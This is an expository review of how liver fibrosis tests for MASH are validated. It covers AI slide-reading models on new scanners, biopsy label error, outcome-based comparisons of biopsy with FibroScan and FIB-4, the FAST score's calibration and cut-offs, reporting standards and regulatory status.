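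Even a model that ranks patients fairly well may need a new threshold. At its default threshold, the deep network was right about cirrhosis in 62% of patients on A, 39% on B1 and 48% on B2. Calling every patient non-cirrhotic would have given the same accuracy. With thresholds chosen from each scanner's biopsy labels, accuracy was 64%, 74% and 71%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each threshold was tested on the same patients used to choose it.

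Training on a few local patients helped the forest more than harmonisation did. Adding 40 labelled examinations from scanner A raised its AUROC for S2 or higher on the remaining patients from 0.57 to 0.77. The AUROC for cirrhosis rose from 0.58 to 0.69 on B1 and from 0.53 to 0.60 on B2. A hospital that wants to use such a model might therefore have to collect several dozen biopsies first, and the model's accuracy would then depend on how well the hospital's pathologists had read them.

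### A new scanner or new pathologists?

From those 40 local labels, a model could learn what a diseased liver looks like on the new machine and where the local pathologists draw the line between stages. Learning either would raise its score at that hospital, but only the first would make it better at recognising fibrosis. If each hospital's pathologists read only that hospital's slides, no way of dividing the data can separate the two effects.

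The result on scanner A is probably the least affected by differences between pathologists. A and B1 appear to belong to the same hospital, so the same pathologists may have staged both groups of patients. If they did, the network's drop from 0.84 to 0.57 on scanner A was mainly due to differences in the images or the patients. But neither Liu and colleagues nor Pritha and colleagues identify the pathologists, so this is a guess.

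The results for the 70 patients from the unseen hospital are harder to interpret. Suppose a model has a true AUROC of 0.85 for cirrhosis at two hospitals, and half the patients at each have cirrhosis. If one hospital's biopsy labels are 90% sensitive and specific and the other's are 80%, and the label errors are independent of the model's, the earlier formula gives measured AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.71. That seven-point drop is about half of the median remainder in LiFS, even though the model is equally good at both hospitals. The effect would be smaller if the label errors were concentrated near the boundary with cirrhosis. Nobody has shown that the unseen hospital's labels were worse, but the published data cannot rule it out.

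A good result on a new scanner could hide errors in the biopsy labels. If pathologists at all three hospitals overstage inflamed livers, a model can learn the same bias and still pass every leave-one-scanner-out test. These tests measure whether a model's agreement with biopsy labels carries over to new equipment, but not whether the labels are correct.

If the hospitals still have the slides, pathologists who do not know which hospital each slide came from could restage the 70 from the unseen hospital together with a similar number from the familiar ones. If the models' AUROCs at the unseen hospital rose sharply against the new stages, the original labels would have caused part of the loss. Little change would give developers better reason to attribute the loss to the images or the patients.

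## Judging tests by what happens to patients

Restaging slides can show that pathologists disagree, but not which of them is right. In 2009, Mehta and colleagues proposed judging tests by what later happens to patients instead. Severe scarring can lead to liver failure, liver cancer, a transplant or death, and doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died. Researchers record each patient's test result, wait several years, and check whether the patients with the worst results were the ones who became ill. They can evaluate biopsy the same way.

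Judging tests by what happens to patients changes the question from diagnosis to prognosis. A diagnostic test should show how much scar a patient has now, and a prognostic test should show how likely the patient is to become seriously ill. The two are related, but a test can be good at one and mediocre at the other.

### Four predictors in the same patients

*Performance of non-invasive tests and histology for the prediction of clinical outcomes* (Mózes, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared biopsy with FibroScan liver stiffness, FIB-4 and the NAFLD fibrosis score (NFS), which combines age, weight, diabetes and blood results. The researchers asked the investigators of 65 studies for individual patients' records and received data from 25. The analysis covered 2,518 patients with fatty liver disease, all of whom had a biopsy and a FibroScan within six months of each other.

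Half the patients had at least 57 months of follow-up. In total, 145 (5.8%) had an event, which meant death from any cause, liver cancer, a transplant or a serious complication of cirrhosis. Of these, 114 had a liver-related event and 31 died of other causes.

The time-dependent AUROC at five years is the probability that a patient who has an event within five years had a worse test result at the start than a patient who reaches five years without one. Some patients lacked the blood results needed for FIB-4 and NFS, so the figures in brackets in the table give biopsy's AUROC in only the patients who had them.

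| Test | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FibroScan stiffness | 0.74 (0.70) | 0.76 (0.72) | 0.79 (0.77) |
| FIB-4 | 0.69 (0.72) | 0.74 (0.74) | 0.81 (0.80) |
| NFS | 0.61 (0.71) | 0.70 (0.73) | 0.76 (0.81) |

None of the differences from biopsy was statistically significant. Mózes and colleagues concluded that the simple tests predicted outcomes as well as biopsy did.

However, some of the published figures are inconsistent. Mózes and colleagues report that biopsy had shown cirrhosis in 17 of the 51 patients (33%) who had an event within five years. But the counts below their survival curves imply 71 events by year four, 45 of them (63%) in patients with cirrhosis. The 51 appear to be patients who were still event-free at five years and had an event later. The AUROCs may have the same problem, because the ten-year figure is given for 316 patients, exactly the number still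 event-free and under observation at ten years.

The next table uses the survival counts for a rough check. It groups patients into the three bands that Mózes and colleagues used for each test, and leaves out anyone whose follow-up ended before year four without an event.

| Test and bands | Events by year 4 (low, middle, high band) | Event-free at year 4 (low, middle, high band) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
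| Biopsy: F0–F2, F3, F4 | 11, 15, 45 | 1,019, 281, 164 | 0.82 |
| Stiffness: under 10, 10–20, 20 kPa or more | 10, 26, 35 | 923, 393, 148 | 0.79 |
| FIB-4: under 1.3, 1.3–2.67, over 2.67 | 5, 16, 45 | 645, 449, 194 | 0.81 |
| NFS: under −1.455, −1.455 to 0.676, over 0.676 | 5, 18, 35 | 473, 448, 206 | 0.76 |

All four tests perform better than in the published analysis, and biopsy is now slightly ahead of stiffness instead of slightly behind. The main conclusion holds because biopsy, stiffness and FIB-4 still perform similarly.

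Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a larger study, *Head-to-head comparison between vibration-controlled transient elastography and histology*, which followed 3,532 patients for a median of 57 months. They counted only liver failure, transplants and deaths from liver disease, and 126 patients had at least one of these outcomes. The five-year AUROC was 0.870 for stiffness and 0.869 for biopsy. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share many investigators and so probably some patients. Both also have an author from Echosens, which makes FibroScan.

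### What equal prediction proves

These results are a good reason for doctors to start with a scan or a blood test when they want to know which patients are in danger. They are weaker evidence that liver stiffness measures scarring as well as biopsy does.

A statistically insignificant difference does not prove that two tests are equal. Mózes and colleagues reported a 95% interval of 0.62–0.81 for biopsy's five-year AUROC and did not set an equivalence margin in advance, whereas PathAI did for AIM-NASH. Even tests with identical AUROCs may identify different patients. If stiffness and biopsy each flag 60 of 100 patients who later become ill, the two groups could be identical or have as few as 20 patients in common.

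Clinical outcomes limit how well a perfect test for cirrhosis can score, much as wrong biopsy labels do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cirrhosis, and that 20% of them and 2% of the others have an event within five years. A test that identified cirrhosis perfectly would flag 20 of the 38 patients with events and clear 882 of the 962 without. Its AUROC for predicting events would be only 0.72. A less accurate test for cirrhosis could match that score if it also detected something else that makes people ill.

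In the data from Mózes and colleagues, the share of patients with an event hardly rose across the early stages (1.8% at F0, 2.3% at F1 and 2.7% at F2), then jumped to 6.8% at F3 and 22.9% at F4 (cirrhosis). Patients with cirrhosis were an eighth of the total but had nearly half of the events. Outcomes can therefore show whether a test detects cirrhosis, but they are of little use for checking whether it can distinguish F1 from F2.

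This is a problem for drug trials, which mostly enrol patients at F2 and F3. Over the whole follow-up, ignoring differences in its length, the five biopsy stages have an AUROC of 0.76 for predicting events. Knowing only whether the biopsy showed cirrhosis gives 0.69. Among the 1,022 patients at F2 or F3, who had 49 events, the stage gives just 0.61. Stiffness might do better or worse in that group, and we can't tell which from its performance in the full sample.

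The comparison may also have been unfair to biopsy. Pathologists at each hospital staged the slides without central reading, so differences in strictness between hospitals would have weakened biopsy's predictions. A consensus panel's stages might have predicted events better. The analysis excluded patients with inadequate biopsies or failed scans, which probably made both methods look better than they are in an ordinary clinic.

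### Predicting death without measuring the liver

FIB-4 can predict deaths partly because it includes age, and older people are more likely to die whatever the state of their livers. The 60-year-old in the earlier example had a FIB-4 score of 2.14. A 30-year-old with identical blood results would score 1.07, below the limit for ruling out advanced fibrosis. NFS includes diabetes and weight as well as age.

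A hazard ratio is the event rate in one group divided by the rate in another. Mózes and colleagues reported a hazard ratio of 17.3 for F4 compared with F0 on biopsy, 10.7 for the highest band of stiffness compared with the lowest, and 18.8 for the highest band of FIB-4 compared with the lowest. The higher ratio for FIB-4 does not show that it predicts events better than stiffness, because it includes the ordinary effect of getting older. The biopsy and stiffness ratios were adjusted for age, sex, weight and diabetes, but FIB-4 was not adjusted for age because age is part of the score.

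A test that measured only liver scarring should not predict cancers outside the liver especially well. At ten years, the AUROC for these cancers was 0.67 for FIB-4 and 0.44 for biopsy. After adjustment for other risk factors, none of the non-invasive tests predicted them significantly. The figures are imprecise because there were only 49 such cancers, but they suggest that some of FIB-4's success has little to do with the liver.

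Researchers can reduce this problem by counting only liver-related events, as Zhang and colleagues did. They can also compare each test with a simple model that uses age, sex, weight and diabetes. A test that adds nothing to that model may still be a convenient summary of risk, but it gives the doctor no information about the liver.

### Rare events, missed events and treatment

Liver disease usually takes years to cause an event. Suppose 5% of patients in a trial would have one within five years, and a drug lowers that risk by 30%, to 3.5%. The trial would need about 2,800 patients in each group, all followed for five years, for an 80% chance of a significant result. Few companies could run a trial like that for every promising drug. If large studies establish that a quicker measurement can reliably substitute for events, later trials could use that measurement instead.

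Outcome records also contain errors. In 20 of the 25 studies that Mózes and colleagues used, the risk of bias in the outcomes was high or unclear, because researchers had collected them from case notes or might have known the test results. Mózes and colleagues recorded events in 5.8% of patients over about 4.8 years, compared with 8.8% over four years in an earlier study in which patients had regular examinations. Most of the difference was in one outcome, a rise in the MELD score to 15 or more. Doctors calculate this score from blood tests to measure how badly the liver is failing, so a rise won't appear in the case notes if nobody ordered the tests. The two studies also had different kinds of patients, so missed events may not explain the whole difference.

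Treating the patients a test flags can also make the test look worse, even though it is as accurate as before. This problem will grow as more patients receive drugs for MASH. If doctors treated the 100 patients with cirrhosis among the 1,000 above and halved their risk, the test would flag 10 of the 28 patients with events instead of 20 of 38, and its AUROC would fall from 0.72 to 0.63. Mózes and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their patients joined between 2003 and 2021, before any drug for the disease was approved. Future studies will have to record who received treatment and when.

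### Do AI scores predict outcomes?

Outcomes can also be used to test whether the decimals in a continuous AI score carry any information. Iyer and colleagues applied AIM-NASH to the first biopsies from STELLAR-3 and STELLAR-4, two trials of a drug that did not work. They tested whether its scores predicted progression to cirrhosis in STELLAR-3, where patients started at F3, and liver-related events in STELLAR-4, where patients already had cirrhosis.

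| Outcome | Continuous AI score | AI stage |
|---|---|---|
| Progression from F3 to cirrhosis | 0.66 (0.60–0.71) | 0.59 (0.55–0.60) |
| Liver-related event in patients with cirrhosis | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.54 (0.47–0.59) |

The continuous score had a significantly higher AUROC for both outcomes. Random decimals would not have raised the AUROC on average, so this is evidence that the score's decimals contain information about patients' outcomes. The score is still a weak predictor, especially of liver-related events, where the interval for its AUROC begins just above chance.

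The result for cirrhosis is harder to interpret because cirrhosis is itself usually diagnosed by biopsy. If the first pathologist mistakenly staged a cirrhotic liver as F3, the program might score it 3.9, and a later biopsy might show cirrhosis. The program's score would be useful as a correction of the first reading, but it would look like a prediction of progression.

Iyer and colleagues also split the patients into slow and rapid progressors, at a score of 3.6 for F3 and 4.6 for cirrhosis. They chose these cut-offs to maximize the difference between the groups, so it will probably shrink in new patients. The program's training data also appear to have included slides from these trials. It was trained on their stages and not their outcomes, which limits the advantage, but a trial not used in development would be a better test.

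The analysis compared two outputs of the same program. Patients within each trial had started at the same stage, so the pathologist's stage could not have distinguished between them. To learn whether the AI predicts outcomes better than a pathologist, researchers would have to score biopsies from patients at every stage and follow those patients for clinical events, as Mózes and colleagues did for liver stiffness.

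Using outcomes as labels could have a larger benefit, because a model trained on stages can learn only the information that stages contain. Iyer and colleagues cite earlier work, on these and related trials, in which AI measurements of inflammation around the portal tracts and of bile duct area were associated with later liver-related events. Neither feature is part of the NAS or the fibrosis stage. The obstacle is the small number of events. Even Mózes and colleagues had only 145 from 25 studies, too few to train a flexible model without a serious risk of memorising them.

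### Does a fall in stiffness mean that a drug worked?

In the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases press release *Noninvasive Liver Test Performs as Well as Biopsy in Predicting Liver Outcomes*, Laurent Castera, a senior investigator on the larger stiffness study, says that stiffness can serve as "a viable alternative endpoint in clinical trials". But the study used only one measurement from each patient. It shows that people with stiff livers do worse, but it doesn't show that a drug that lowers stiffness would improve their outcomes.

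Liver stiffness comes from both scar and inflammation. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a patient's stiffness is 12 kPa, with 9 from scar and 3 from inflammation. A drug that removed all the inflammation would lower stiffness by 25% without healing any scar. In untreated patients, a 25% fall might usually mean that scar had receded, and might therefore predict fewer clinical events. In patients on the drug, the same fall could be much weaker evidence of either.

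Some evidence links changes in liver stiffness to outcomes, mostly in untreated patients. Slides from Echosens (2025) describe a study of 10,920 people with at least two measurements, of whom 1.1% had a liver-related event. Among those who started at 10 kPa or more, a rise or fall of 30% predicted events. A literature review by the Forum for Collaborative Research (2025) found that repeated measurements improved prediction, except in models that already included the latest one. A patient's current stiffness apparently matters more than earlier readings. That is encouraging for using stiffness as an endpoint, provided it also holds when a drug lowers stiffness.

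Experts are less hesitant. AGA's *Delphi panel backs liver stiffness measures for monitoring MASH therapy* reports that, in a panel of 23 specialists, 95% agreed that a fall in liver stiffness is an important way to assess treatment in practice and may stand in for long-term outcomes. But expert agreement can't replace a trial. The most direct test would be to measure stiffness in several large trials of different drugs and check whether the drugs that lower it most also prevent the most events.

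Biopsy endpoints have not passed that test either. Regulators accept them because they are plausible, but outcome data already cast doubt on one of them, the resolution of MASH. In *MASH Fibrosis, Not Resolution, Predicts Mortality*, Joszt and Younossi (2026) discuss data in which MASH did not predict death after adjustment for fibrosis stage. Zobair Younossi, a liver specialist at Georgetown University, argues that this finding should influence how trials define success.

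In some studies, pathologists diagnose MASH less reliably than they stage fibrosis, and a noisier label tends to look less predictive when the same model includes a cleaner one. MASH also causes fibrosis, so adjusting for fibrosis excludes much of the harm MASH has already done from the estimate of its effect. Resolving MASH could still prevent later scarring.

### What regulators accept in 2026

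Because clinical events take so long to occur, the FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a "reasonably likely surrogate endpoint", a measurement that probably predicts clinical benefit. For MASH without cirrhosis, it accepts two such endpoints, resolution of MASH and improvement in fibrosis, and both require biopsies.

The FDA explained its reluctance to use scans and blood tests in a workshop paper, *Non-invasive tests as Diagnostic Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints for NASH Clinical Trials* (2023). It supported using them in early trials and to choose patients for biopsy in phase 3 trials. But it objected that none could detect inflammation and ballooning, and that elastography could not separate inflammation from scar. It considered the data too limited for these tests to replace biopsy in measuring whether a drug works. Validating liver stiffness only against biopsy would also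 build "a surrogate on a surrogate", which an FDA official warned against, according to Sutter (2023) in *NASH Drug Development*.

In August 2025, the FDA accepted a letter of intent to qualify liver stiffness, measured by FibroScan-type devices, as a reasonably likely surrogate endpoint (FDA, 2025). The proposal covers adults with MASH and moderate to advanced fibrosis but no cirrhosis. Fierce Biotech's *FDA considers noninvasive liver endpoint for clinical trials* reports that Echosens submitted the letter with support from Eli Lilly, Boehringer Ingelheim and Novo Nordisk.

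Acceptance of the letter is the first of three steps, and it does not allow a company to use stiffness in place of biopsy when seeking approval. Echosens must next agree with the agency on what data it will collect and how it will validate the measurement before it can submit the full evidence. The whole process took more than five years for AIM-NASH.

In November 2026, the interviewer in Loomba (2026), *MASH Follow-Up Gaps Start With Low Recognition*, still described biopsy as the regulatory standard for drug approval, although doctors in community practice rarely use it. Many patients will therefore start treatment because of a scan or blood test, even though the drug they take was approved based on biopsy results.

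## What a tool must show before clinicians rely on it: the FAST score and current standards

Doctors who treat MASH without a biopsy need a test that finds patients with both active disease and scarring. Researchers designed the FibroScan-AST (FAST) score to do this. It is a short formula rather than an AI model, but its developers also fitted it to biopsy labels. Other researchers have since tested it on thousands of patients, so it shows how a test's results can change between a good first study and ordinary use.

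### How FAST was built and tested

FAST combines three measurements. A FibroScan examination supplies liver stiffness, in kPa, and the controlled attenuation parameter (CAP), in dB/m, which estimates liver fat from how quickly ultrasound fades in the tissue. A blood test supplies the enzyme AST. The formula is

FAST = eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ), where x = −1.65 + 1.07 × ln(stiffness) + 2.66 × 10⁻⁸ × CAP³ − 63.3 ÷ AST.

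The result, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability of at-risk MASH (active MASH with fibrosis of F2 or higher). A patient with a stiffness of 10, a CAP of 320 and an AST of 40 scores 0.53. With the same scan, an AST of 25 would give 0.30 and an AST of 80 would give 0.71.

Newsome, Sasso and colleagues (2020), in *FibroScan-AST (FAST) score*, fitted the formula to data from 350 patients at seven English liver centres. Two pathologists read each biopsy independently and resolved any disagreements together. The researchers chose two cut-offs. A score of 0.35 or less rules out at-risk MASH, and 90% of the patients who had it scored higher. A score of 0.67 or more rules it in, and 90% of the patients without it scored lower. For the 39% of patients who scored between the cut-offs, the result was inconclusive. Echosens, which makes FibroScan, part-funded the study and helped design it, analyse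 the data and write the paper.

The researchers next applied the formula and both cut-offs, unchanged, to 1,026 patients in seven other studies.

| Group | Patients | With at-risk MASH | AUROC | Sensitivity at 0.35 | Positive predictive value at 0.67 | Mean biopsy length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England (derivation) | 350 | 50% | 0.80 | 90% | 83% | 23 mm |
| Turkey | 129 | 57% | 0.74 | 91% | 78% | 30 mm |
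| Hong Kong | 83 | 43% | 0.85 | 94% | 81% | 23 mm |
| France, liver patients | 182 | 43% | 0.80 | 88% | 76% | 29 mm |
| Malaysia | 176 | 20% | 0.85 | 94% | 54% | 15 mm |
| France, bariatric surgery | 110 | 15% | 0.95 | 100% | 63% | 12 mm |
| United States, screening | 242 | 12% | 0.86 | 64% | 78% | 14 mm |
| Wenzhou, China | 104 | 9% | 0.84 | 89% | 33% | Not given |

The AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.95, and case mix probably explains much of the variation. In the Turkish group, 95% of patients had MASH, so the score mostly had to separate F2 from F1. In the bariatric surgery group, 59% had no fibrosis.

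FAST's cut-offs did not always work well, even when its AUROC was good. The American patients were having routine colonoscopies, and their median AST was 22, compared with 36 in England. FAST had an AUROC of 0.86 in this group, but its lower cut-off missed 10 of the 28 patients who had at-risk MASH.

Some groups were also too small to test a cut-off. In Wenzhou, FAST detected eight of the nine patients with at-risk MASH, a sensitivity with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to almost 100%. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the disease and 100 without it, but none of the seven groups had 100 patients with at-risk MASH.

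### Calibration and short biopsies

A score is well calibrated if, among patients given a 60% probability of disease, about 60 in 100 have it. The AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every patient's score would leave it unchanged.

FAST was well calibrated in the Turkish group and the French liver patients, and partly calibrated in the Hong Kong group. It overestimated the risk in the other four groups, where 9–20% of patients had at-risk MASH. Some overestimation is expected when a formula is used in a group where the disease is rarer. Among the English patients, half of whom had the disease, a score of 0.67 means a probability of about 67%. If only a fifth of patients had it and nothing else differed, the same test results would mean a probability of 33%.

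Newsome and colleagues suggest that future researchers could recalibrate the score for such populations. But their table suggests a second possible cause, short biopsies. The groups in which FAST was best calibrated had average biopsy lengths of 23–30 mm, while three of the four in which it overestimated risk averaged 12–15 mm. Small cores tend to make disease look milder. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have at-risk MASH, but the pathologist misses it in 10 of them because their cores are short. A perfectly calibrated score would predict 40 cases, the pathologist would find 30, and the score would appear to overestimate risk.

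The patients with short biopsies also had softer livers on average, so they probably did have less disease. The published figures can't separate the two explanations, but if short cores caused part of the problem, recalibrating to those biopsies would build their error into the score. Researchers could check this by testing calibration separately in patients with long cores.

### The same test in a liver clinic and in primary care

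The largest later validation is a meta-analysis by Malandris, Arampidis and colleagues (2024), *FibroScan-AST score for diagnosing fibrotic MASH*, which pooled 16 studies with 8,838 participants. ConsultantLive's *Study Suggests Value of Noninvasive FibroScan-AST Score for Ruling Out Fibrotic MASH* reports a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 87% at the upper cut-off, and a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 52% at the lower one.

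The table applies these figures to 10,000 people in each of two settings. Malandris and colleagues used the 30% prevalence, and the 5% is an assumed figure for primary care.

| | Liver clinic (30% have at-risk MASH) | Primary care (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, score 0.67 or more | 1,350 | 225 |
| Not diseased, score 0.67 or more | 910 | 1,235 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 15% |
| Diseased, score 0.35 or less | 360 | 60 |
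| Not diseased, score 0.35 or less | 3,640 | 4,940 |
| Negative predictive value | 91% | 99% |

In the liver clinic, a doctor who treated everyone with a high score would treat two people without at-risk MASH for every three with it. In primary care, the doctor would treat more than five people without it for every one with it. Malandris and colleagues conclude that FAST can help rule out at-risk MASH, but a high score needs a second test even in a specialist clinic.

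The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they differed in the American screening group. At the upper cut-off, sensitivity was only 25% and specificity was 99%. At that group's prevalence, the pooled figures would predict that 32% of high scores were correct, but seven of nine (78%) were. Healthy people from outside a liver clinic seldom have stiff livers, so they produce fewer false positives. Nine patients are too few to show that FAST works in screening, but the example shows why developers have to measure predictive values in each setting where they expect doctors to use the test.

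### Why the cut-off has to stay fixed

Ravaioli, Dajti and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic accuracy of FibroScan-AST (FAST) score for the non-invasive identification of patients*, pooled 12 studies and reported a sensitivity of 89% at the lower cut-off and a specificity of 89% at the upper one. These figures don't describe performance at a single cut-off. A test with both this sensitivity and this specificity would have a positive predictive value of 76% at the pooled prevalence of 28%, but the abstract reports 65%.

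Researchers also change the cut-offs. *MAST versus FAST for active fibrotic MASH* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined four studies that compared FAST with MAST, a similar score based on MRI. Across these studies, the upper cut-off for FAST ranged from 0.47 to 0.67, and sensitivity from 22% to 97%. The highest sensitivity appears to come from the study with the lowest cut-off. An average of results from different cut-offs does not describe how the test performs at any single cut-off a doctor could use.

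Results were mixed when researchers kept the published cut-offs. *Non-invasive tests for fibrotic MASH for reducing screen failure in therapeutic trials* found that FAST still had a sensitivity of around 90% at its lower cut-off and a specificity of around 90% at its upper one. It also tested FNI, another score for at-risk MASH. FNI's upper cut-off had a specificity of only 51%, and its lower one ruled out only 8% of patients.

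In the prospective LITMUS study, Pavlides and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.73 for FAST, compared with 0.79 in an earlier meta-analysis. They suspect that retrospective designs and unusual patient groups inflated the older figure. At the upper cut-off, though, FAST had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 86%, close to the pooled results from Malandris and colleagues.

Using a different cut-off for some patients may be justified, but it creates a new test. In Healio's *Q&A* (2023), Stephen Harrison, one of FAST's developers, recommends an upper cut-off of 0.5 for patients whose HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, is 6.5% or more, and 0.67 for everyone else. He bases this on data from 2,173 people who had biopsies while being screened for drug trials. Other researchers would need to test the two cut-offs in new patients before doctors could assume that they improve on the original.

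### Cheap alternatives, subgroups and missing results

FAST needs a FibroScan, so it should do better than both a blood test alone and the stiffness reading that the same scan already provides. In *Validation of the accuracy of the FAST™ score for detecting patients*, Woreta, Van Natta and colleagues (2022) made both comparisons in 585 NASH CRN patients. The AUROC for at-risk MASH was 0.81 for FAST, 0.77 for stiffness, 0.76 for AST and 0.73 for FIB-4. FAST was significantly better than each, but its lead over stiffness was small.

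FAST does not always outperform stiffness alone. *Comparison of FibroScan-Aspartate Aminotransferase (FAST) Score and Other Non-invasive Surrogates* reports that, in 251 patients, stiffness alone had a higher AUROC for at-risk MASH than FAST (0.81 versus 0.71). Comparisons between tests should use measures that suit both. Newsome and colleagues report that FAST's upper cut-off identified 49% of patients with at-risk MASH and FIB-4's identified 7%, but FIB-4's cut-offs were designed for advanced fibrosis.

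An overall AUROC can also hide differences between groups of patients. Woreta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.91 in 89 non-white patients and 0.78 in 460 white patients. The difference would remain significant after correction for their nine subgroup comparisons, though the smaller group combined several ethnicities. Pavlides and colleagues would have had difficulty checking this result because 94% of their patients were white.

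Studies should also report failed and missing tests. Newsome and colleagues' validation groups excluded anyone with fewer than ten valid FibroScan measurements, missing data or an uninterpretable biopsy. Two of the groups had only the standard probe, so they also excluded patients with a body-mass index above 32. Of the 357 patients analysed by Pavlides and colleagues, only 190 had a FAST score. A clinic needs to know how many of its patients will get no result, and whether they differ from the rest. Studies of slide-reading models should likewise report how many slides the model or the pathologist rejected.

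### Does using the test help patients?

Even a correct FAST result can mislead a doctor who misunderstands what the score detects. Of the 61 patients with cirrhosis in the study by Woreta and colleagues, 26 did not have at-risk MASH, because cirrhotic livers can lose the features of active disease. A low score in one of those patients would count as correct, but sending the patient home would be dangerous. A clinic that uses FAST therefore still has to check the stiffness reading separately.

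Doctors have also begun to use FAST to track response to treatment, which its developers did not test. In AJMC (2026), roughly 40–47% of 712 people who took resmetirom for an average of 5.7 months met thresholds for a response on stiffness, ALT and FAST. As with stiffness, a study that compares one score with one biopsy does not show that a falling score means the liver is healing. Woreta and colleagues list the lack of repeated measurements as a limitation of their study.

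Accuracy studies also can't show whether patients benefit. An accurate test could change nothing if, for example, doctors order a biopsy whatever the score. To measure the benefit, researchers could randomly assign clinics to use FAST or their usual methods, then compare how many biopsies the clinics perform, how many patients they treat correctly and how many serious cases they miss. A similar trial of an AI tool would also show whether doctors trust it too much.

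### What the standards ask about the biopsy

Four documents cover most of these requirements. STARD-AI (2025) lists what researchers should report when they test the accuracy of a diagnostic AI. TRIPOD+AI (2024) does the same for studies that develop or test a prediction model, whether it uses AI or ordinary statistics. Reviewers can use PROBAST+AI (2025) to judge the quality and risk of bias of such models, and QUADAS-2 (2011) to do so for studies of diagnostic accuracy.

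| Document | What it asks about the reference standard |
|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Describe it in enough detail for others to repeat it, explain why it was chosen, and state whether its readers knew the index test's result |
| TRIPOD+AI | Define the outcome and how it was assessed; if this took judgement, describe the assessors' qualifications |
| PROBAST+AI | Judge whether the outcome was defined suitably and determined in the same way for everyone, without knowledge of the model's inputs |
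| QUADAS-2 | Judge whether the reference standard is likely to classify patients correctly, and whether its readers were blinded |

None of these standards sets a minimum for agreement between pathologists or for biopsy length. A paper can report everything that STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI require even if the test it describes is bad. Newsome and colleagues followed the original TRIPOD guideline, but their main text gives no figure for how often the two pathologists agreed.

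QUADAS-2 asks whether the reference standard is likely to be right, but reviewers often treat blinding as enough. Liu and colleagues rated all four of their studies at low risk of bias for the reference standard because the pathologists had not seen the other results. Blinding prevents a pathologist from copying the index test, but the biopsy can still miss a patch of scar and pathologists can still disagree about whether a cell is ballooned. For liver disease, reviewers could sensibly add questions about biopsy length, the number of readers, their kappa and how their scores were combined.

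These details may affect the results. Malandris and colleagues found that FAST's accuracy at the upper cut-off varied with the number of pathologists who read the biopsies (p = 0.03). Label noise would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because they examined several possible influences across just 15 studies.

### How often studies comply

Even FAST, which is unusually well tested, has a weak evidence base by these standards. ConsultantLive reports concerns about bias in 12 of the 16 studies in the meta-analysis, either because of how researchers selected patients or because they did not make clear whether the people interpreting FAST knew the biopsy result. Some of the studies may also have included the same patients as each other. Malandris and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low.

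AI models for slides have weaker evidence behind them. Allaume and colleagues reviewed 42 studies and found that none had used prospectively collected data and most had a high risk of bias in at least one area. They found no external validation in the 20 studies of non-tumour liver disease. Some models were developed on very few slides, including a classifier of liver fat that used only 18.

A 2026 systematic review of AI for diagnosing fibrosis in fatty liver disease still found that few models had been externally validated. The review also covers blood tests and scans, so it does not show how much slide-reading models in particular have improved. External validation is also only a first step. The LiFS models were tested on an unseen scanner, and most did badly.

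### What device regulators add

Software that doctors use for diagnosis usually has to satisfy medical device law. In the United States, the FDA clears most AI devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to a product already on the market. Newer kinds of device need a fuller review. The FDA looks at the labelling, the maker's quality controls and the evidence for the stated use, but often does not require a trial showing that patients do better. A maker can also submit a plan for future changes. If the FDA accepts it, the maker can update the model within the plan without applying again.

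In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs review by an independent organisation called a notified body. Programs that interpret blood or tissue samples fall under a separate regulation for laboratory tests, which requires evidence that the result is related to the disease, that the test measures reliably, and that it performs well in the intended patients. Makers must keep collecting evidence after the product goes on sale. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for AI in devices that need outside review.

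The FDA's approval of FibroScan does not validate the FAST score, which is built on it. According to Woreta and colleagues, the FDA accepted FibroScan in 2013 as an aid to managing patients with liver disease, seven years before FAST existed.

AIM-NASH is qualified for use in drug trials, but this does not permit hospitals to diagnose patients with it. The distinction is reasonable. In a randomised trial, a program that wrongly stages one patient in five makes about the same number of errors in both groups, and enrolling more patients can make up for some of the lost power. In a clinic, each error affects one patient's treatment, and averaging over other patients does not correct it.

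### What liver specialists want

*The Asian Pacific Association of the Study of the Liver expert survey* asked 23 hepatologists and 13 pathologists about biopsy and AI. Twenty of the hepatologists (87%) but only six of the pathologists (46%) called biopsy an imperfect reference standard for developing non-invasive tests.

They agreed more about AI. All but one in each group thought it could help pathologists grade and stage MASH, and 32 of the 36 thought it should supplement rather than replace human review in the clinic. All 36 wanted defined standards for interpreting biopsies, for data quality and for expert oversight of AI models.

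Thirty of the 36 also agreed that AI readings of fibrosis could serve as the comparator for new non-invasive tests. That would make the labels more consistent, but it would not remove sampling error or the program's own biases. If a program stages too many F2 biopsies as F3, as AIM-NASH may do, a blood test that repeats the error would look more accurate than one that does not.

The enthusiasm came from a group with limited experience, as only five of the 13 pathologists had used digital pathology or AI to assess liver tissue. The organisers chose whom to invite, and about a third of those invited did not take part. One of the survey's authors works for HistoIndex, and the paper proposes adding continuous scores such as the company's qFibrosis to ordinary staging.

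### Local testing and its cost

FAST's predictive values ranged from 33% to 81% across the seven outside groups, so a published average is a poor guide to how the score will perform at any one hospital. There is therefore strong reason to test a tool locally before relying on it, although proper testing takes a lot of biopsies.

To check that FAST's lower cut-off still detects 90% of patients with at-risk MASH, to within about six percentage points, a clinic needs biopsies from about 100 patients who have the condition. That means about 330 biopsies if 30% of its patients have the condition, or 2,000 in primary care, where 5% do. Pavlides and colleagues put the risk of serious bleeding from a biopsy at 0.6% and of death at 0.1%. At those rates, the primary care study could be expected to cause about 12 serious bleeds and two deaths, and no ethics committee should approve that much harm to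 check a screening test.

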